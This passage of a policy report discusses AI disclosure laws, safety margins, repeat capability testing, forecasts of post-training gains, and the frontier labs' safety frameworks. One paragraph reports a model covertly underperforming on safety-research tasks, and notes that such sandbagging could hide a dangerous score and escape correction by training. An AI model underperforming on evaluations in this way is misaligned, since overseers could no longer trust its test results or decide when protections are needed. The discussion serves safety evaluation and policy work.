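| EU AI Act | That a model has reached the threshold for systemic risk, or will | The European Commission | Two weeks | The Commission publishes a list of such models |
| EU code, new models | A detailed report on the model's risks and safeguards | The EU's AI Office | Normally by the time the model goes on the market | A summary, where needed to manage the risks |
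| EU code, incidents | Serious incidents | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Not as a rule |

The quarterly summaries under SB 53 come closest to what Kokotajlo asked for, but they go to a state office, and California exempts them from its public-records law. The office may be able to act on them, but independent researchers and most software companies learn nothing from them. Three months is also a long time between summaries at the current pace. If OpenAI's loss keeps falling seven times as fast as before, each quarter will bring as much improvement as 21 months did under the old trend.

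The incident reporting rules leave out many early warning signs. Under SB 53, a loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or injury. Deception by a model is reportable if the model uses it to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk. Staff could therefore see a model do something alarming in an ordinary test and not be required to report it. However, SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities, so information can also leave the company that way.

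European law is less clear about models that nobody outside the company uses. The AI Act's duties mostly depend on a developer placing a model on the market. Its preamble exempts models used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product and do not affect people's rights, but also says the relevant duties should always apply to models with systemic risk. The preamble guides courts but does not bind them. Under the code, the report on a new model must describe how the developer has used it, including to build other models, but that report may not arrive until the model goes on sale.

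Neither set of rules would have required OpenAI to publish its loss record in February. A faster decline in the loss or a proof is not an incident, and does not by itself amount to an assessment of catastrophic risk. In the autumn, the public learned about these models mainly from companies that chose to disclose information and from insiders who spoke anonymously to reporters.

Outside assessors could provide some of what the law does not. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes METR's findings after Anthropic gave it unusual access. METR could publish its broad conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep other developers from using it. METR was free to disclose the redactions and say how much its findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore know where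 evidence is missing, but they can't check the conclusions.

OpenAI began a similar programme in November with METR and three other organisations. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out terms for secure work on site, conflicts of interest, disputes and the timing of publication. Such assessors could also check companies' claims of restraint. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote in an essay that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, and that this had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. The Rupture Brief notes that the essay names no outside verifier.

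## Safety margins and repeat testing

A developer can assume before release that its model will improve, and switch on protections while the model still scores below the level it considers dangerous. It can then repeat the tests after release to check whether it allowed for enough improvement. With this approach, safety depends less on spotting each gain in time and more on how well the developer estimates the total improvement.

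### How a margin works

Suppose a developer decides that models above a certain score need stricter protections, such as filters on requests or limits on who can use them. The developer can start those protections at a lower score, leaving a gap that Davidson and colleagues call a *safety buffer*. The developer can also make the test easier to pass, to get an earlier warning. In 2023, Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts, and treated a threshold as reached if the model passed at least half the tasks. A low pass mark makes sense because a little more training can make a model succeed reliably at a task it rarely completed before.

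METR also recommends a safety margin because the developer may improve the model before the next round of tests. Malicious or reckless outsiders may improve it too, especially if they have stolen its parameters. METR ran its GPT-4 experiment partly to estimate roughly how much improvement a margin would have to cover.

Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 60% on some test, and its developer expects better prompts and scaffolds to add 15 points after release. The developer would then apply protections to any model that scores 45% or more.

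| Score at release | Protections? | After the expected gain of 15 points | After a gain of 25 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | No | 45% | 55% |
| 40% | No | 55% | 65%, dangerous and unprotected |
| 44% | No | 59% | 69%, dangerous and unprotected |
| 50% | Yes | 65%, protected | 75%, protected |

Suppose a model is dangerous once it scores 60%, and a developer adds protections to any model that scores at least 45% at release. If later gains are 15 points, no unprotected model reaches 60%. If they are 25 points, every model that scored from 35% to just under 45% at release becomes dangerous without protections. A margin of 25 points would prevent this, but the developer would also have to restrict weaker models, some of which might never improve enough to be dangerous.

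Repeat testing can make up for a margin that is too small. Suppose the model that started at 44% gains its 25 points evenly over a year. It would reach 60% after about 7.7 months. A test at six months would find it at 56.5%, leaving about seven weeks to add protections. A developer that tested once a year would find out more than four months late. If all 25 points came at once in the second month, even the six-month test would be too late.

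The safety margin has to cover any capabilities the model could gain before the next test and while the developer is responding. A developer that tests more often can therefore use a smaller margin.

### Forecasting the gains

To set a margin, the developer needs a forecast. SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, published an early attempt in 2024, mainly because it wanted to assess the risk from models whose parameters had been released or stolen. Lifland, Becker and Campos, in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, built on the compute-equivalent gains that Davidson and colleagues had collected. Their method had five steps:

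1. List about 20 techniques published between 2020 and 2023, with the gain from each.
2. Adjust each gain to fit an average task. For example, they took a web-browsing technique to be worth about 20 on question answering. Because it helped with only some kinds of task, they multiplied this by 2/5 to get 8.
3. Discount techniques that overlap with earlier ones of the same kind. Giving a model a few solved examples had a gain of 26, and chain of thought had a gain of 3. They counted only the square root of the 3, for a total of about 45.
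4. Combine the totals for the five kinds of technique, from the largest *G*₁ to the smallest *G*₅, as *G*₁ × *G*₂^*M* × *G*₃^(*M*²) × *G*₄^(*M*³) × *G*₅^(*M*⁴), with *M* set at 0.6.
5. Repeat the calculation for different dates and fit a trend.

The constant *M* controls how well different kinds of technique work together. If *M* were 1, the gains would multiply. By late 2023 the five totals were 169, 161, 45, 44 and 16, which multiply to about 860 million. With *M* at 0.6, the formula gives about 45,000.

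The trend was a tenfold compute-equivalent gain a year. The result depends heavily on *M*, which Lifland and colleagues chose largely by judgement.

We can compare their estimates with the sixfold buffer that an earlier version of Anthropic's voluntary rules for catastrophic risks called for, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). If we read both figures as multiples of training computation, later techniques would use up that buffer in 6 to 16 months.

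| Value of *M* | Gain per year | Time to use up a sixfold buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 times | 16 months |
| 0.45 | 6 times | 12 months |
| 0.6 | 10 times | 9 months |
| 0.8 | 40 times | 6 months |

Lifland and colleagues asked readers not to take the tenfold figure too seriously. They called many of their inputs guesses, and their "average task" has no clear definition. Part of the trend also reflects newer techniques often using more computation per answer. Their running total for data techniques rises from 30 to 134 at a step that should add nothing by their own rule, perhaps because their table leaves out a technique.

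A deeper problem is that the data come from many different models, whereas a safety margin has to cover the gains of one. One model's gains probably slow as people use up the best ideas, and they probably have a limit. Lifland and colleagues, for example, doubted that any enhancement could make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming.

Later evidence also suggests caution about extending the trend. Pimpale and colleagues' forecast, based mostly on older models, greatly overestimated how much elicitation would add to coding scores by January 2026. A developer that had used it to set a safety margin for programming would have made the margin too large.

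Lifland and colleagues concluded that the field needed experiments that keep the model fixed, combine techniques and measure scores directly on tasks related to dangerous abilities. That would give developers a safety margin in the same units as their test scores, which matters because a tenfold gain in training computation could mean 2 points on one test and 30 on another.

### Whose efforts the tests have to match

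According to Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a test can put an upper limit on the danger only if the testers get at least as much out of the model as any later user would. The developer therefore has to argue that its testers are at least as capable as the attackers they stand in for.

Testers can plausibly match some attackers. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors standing in for terrorists who work alone. The contractors probably outnumber the terrorists and have better skills. They also keep up over time because they can read the same published research on new scaffolds and training methods.

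The argument is weaker for a well-funded group that keeps its methods to itself. The hackers behind the 2025 espionage campaign built their own scaffold. Testers could not have copied it from a published paper and would have had to invent one as good.

Techniques also keep improving after the tests. Redwood Research doubts that any team of testers could stand in for "the entirety of the ML research community" over the following years. It suggests forecasting the improvements and repeating the tests as techniques change, so that each round only has to cover the period until the next. This works as long as the model stays on the developer's servers, because the developer can respond if a new test goes badly.

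Repeating the tests does little for an open-weight model, because the developer can't change the copies people already have. The safety margin at release has to cover every technique people find for as long as they use the model. A model's total gains probably have a limit, so such a margin may exist, but nobody knows how large it is. Before release, a careful developer has to train the model for the dangerous task, as an attacker would, and then allow for methods that don't exist yet.

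Margins and repeat tests can also fail if a model does not show its full ability. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in coding tasks described as safety research, and about 16% in matched tasks described as capabilities research. If a model held back to the same degree in the invented example, a true score of 60% would appear as 37.5%, below the level that triggers protections.

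Redwood Research considers further training on the dangerous task a possible remedy for models that hold back on tests, because a model that holds back during training gets lower rewards. This only works if the graders can tell poor work from good work and the model also holds back on the training tasks, so a model that underperformed only on a few important tests could escape correction. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may have stronger hidden abilities than it believes.

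### What developers promise

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template that gives an example of a strict policy for developers whose models are behind the most capable ones but may catch up. Once a model passes certain scores, the developer must test it for dangerous abilities at least every six months to catch the effects of later enhancements. The developer must also test any new model trained with at least four times as much *effective computation*, which is training computation adjusted for more efficient methods.

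Testers can rule out an ability only if the model still fails after the kind of effort a malicious group might make if it had the model's parameters. If they can't rule it out, the developer has to add the necessary protections or stop development and deployment until it can.

Anthropic used to have similar rules but has loosened them. Version 3.4 of its policy took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December.

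| | First version, 2023 | Version 2.0, October 2024 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowance for later gains | Sixfold buffer | Informal estimates of how later research would change test results | No set figure |
| New tests or reports | Tests every three months | Tests after a fourfold rise in effective computation or six months of enhancements | A Risk Report every three to six months |
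| If a model crosses a line | Pause if protections are not ready | No training or deployment without adequate protections | Keep certain protections, and delay under conditions that depend on competitors |

Anthropic (2026) explains some of these changes in its version history. In the policy's first year, Anthropic finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests left out basic elicitation techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting, which GPT-3 users had discovered four years earlier. In one area, the tests weren't designed to establish the sixfold buffer. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

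Anthropic doubled the interval between tests to six months so that its teams would not have to rush. At the same time, it dropped the fixed buffer because it could not confidently predict how large it needed to be. Each decision is defensible, since a careful test can find abilities that a hurried one misses, and a precise number with no evidence behind it gives false comfort. But the two decisions conflict, because a longer interval gives a model more time to improve between tests and so calls for a larger buffer.

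Under version 3.4, each Risk Report must cover every publicly available model and include test results, but the policy doesn't specify how recent those results must be. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Neither rule applies if users discover a new ability in a model that is already released, so Anthropic could wait for the next Risk Report, which might be up to six months away.

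The consequences of crossing a capability threshold have changed most. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy promised to pause development and deployment if the company couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow those recommendations on its own.

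Anthropic does promise to keep protections at least as strong as its present ones against people with basic technical training who want help making known chemical or biological weapons. It also promises to delay development and deployment as needed in two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly leads its competitors. It then needs a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe.
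- Every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained that risk. Anthropic then has to match their protections.

Otherwise, Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide what to do. They must explain publicly whether they think the benefits justify the risks. The policy does not require Anthropic to withdraw a released model that crosses a threshold.

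Anthropic's reason is that a careful developer who pauses alone may leave the field to developers with weaker protections. This is a serious argument about training new models, but it is less convincing for a model already on sale, because the company can often add a filter or restrict a feature without stopping its research.

OpenAI relies more on judgement than on a timetable. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out rules for abilities that could cause severe harm. In May 2026, OpenAI added a document to show how it meets new laws, but wrote that the earlier framework "remains the foundation" of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

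OpenAI treats any single round of tests as a lower limit on what a model can do, but sets no numerical margin. It reassesses a released model after a significant change, such as letting customers train it further, and tracks new elicitation techniques to see whether its tests need updating. Its 2023 draft called for new tests whenever effective computation more than doubled. OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards before it releases a model that reaches its High level, and during development as well if the model reaches Critical.

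In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a reviewer welcomed the clearer structure but complained that OpenAI had not specified how sure it must be that its safeguards work. Without that standard, outsiders can't easily tell whether the company has kept its promise.

OpenAI did act on uncertain evidence in one case. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, which it had not yet released. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of tests. A developer that responds when it can't rule out an ability, without waiting for proof, gets some of the protection of a safety margin, even if it has never set a numerical one.

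Google DeepMind has linked its safety margin to its testing schedule. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, it aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective computation and every three months of progress in further training. It planned tests that would raise an alarm if a model might reach a dangerous level of capability before the next round, and it would then draw up a response plan. Its February 2025 revision kept the alarm but dropped the fixed intervals, and it has revised the framework again since then. The alarm is the right idea, but outsiders can't judge whether the margin is large enough without a stated interval.

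A wide margin costs a company sales, and its competitors may not leave one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes laws that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and would place independent evaluators inside the companies. Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which says it can't commit to some of these rules alone. A law could require every developer it covers to leave a margin, but someone would still have to decide how large.

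Anthropic has also gone further than its written policy requires. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that on 30 November the company announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models, so that safety and security measures could keep up. The pause applies only to new models, so people can still find new uses for those Anthropic has already released.
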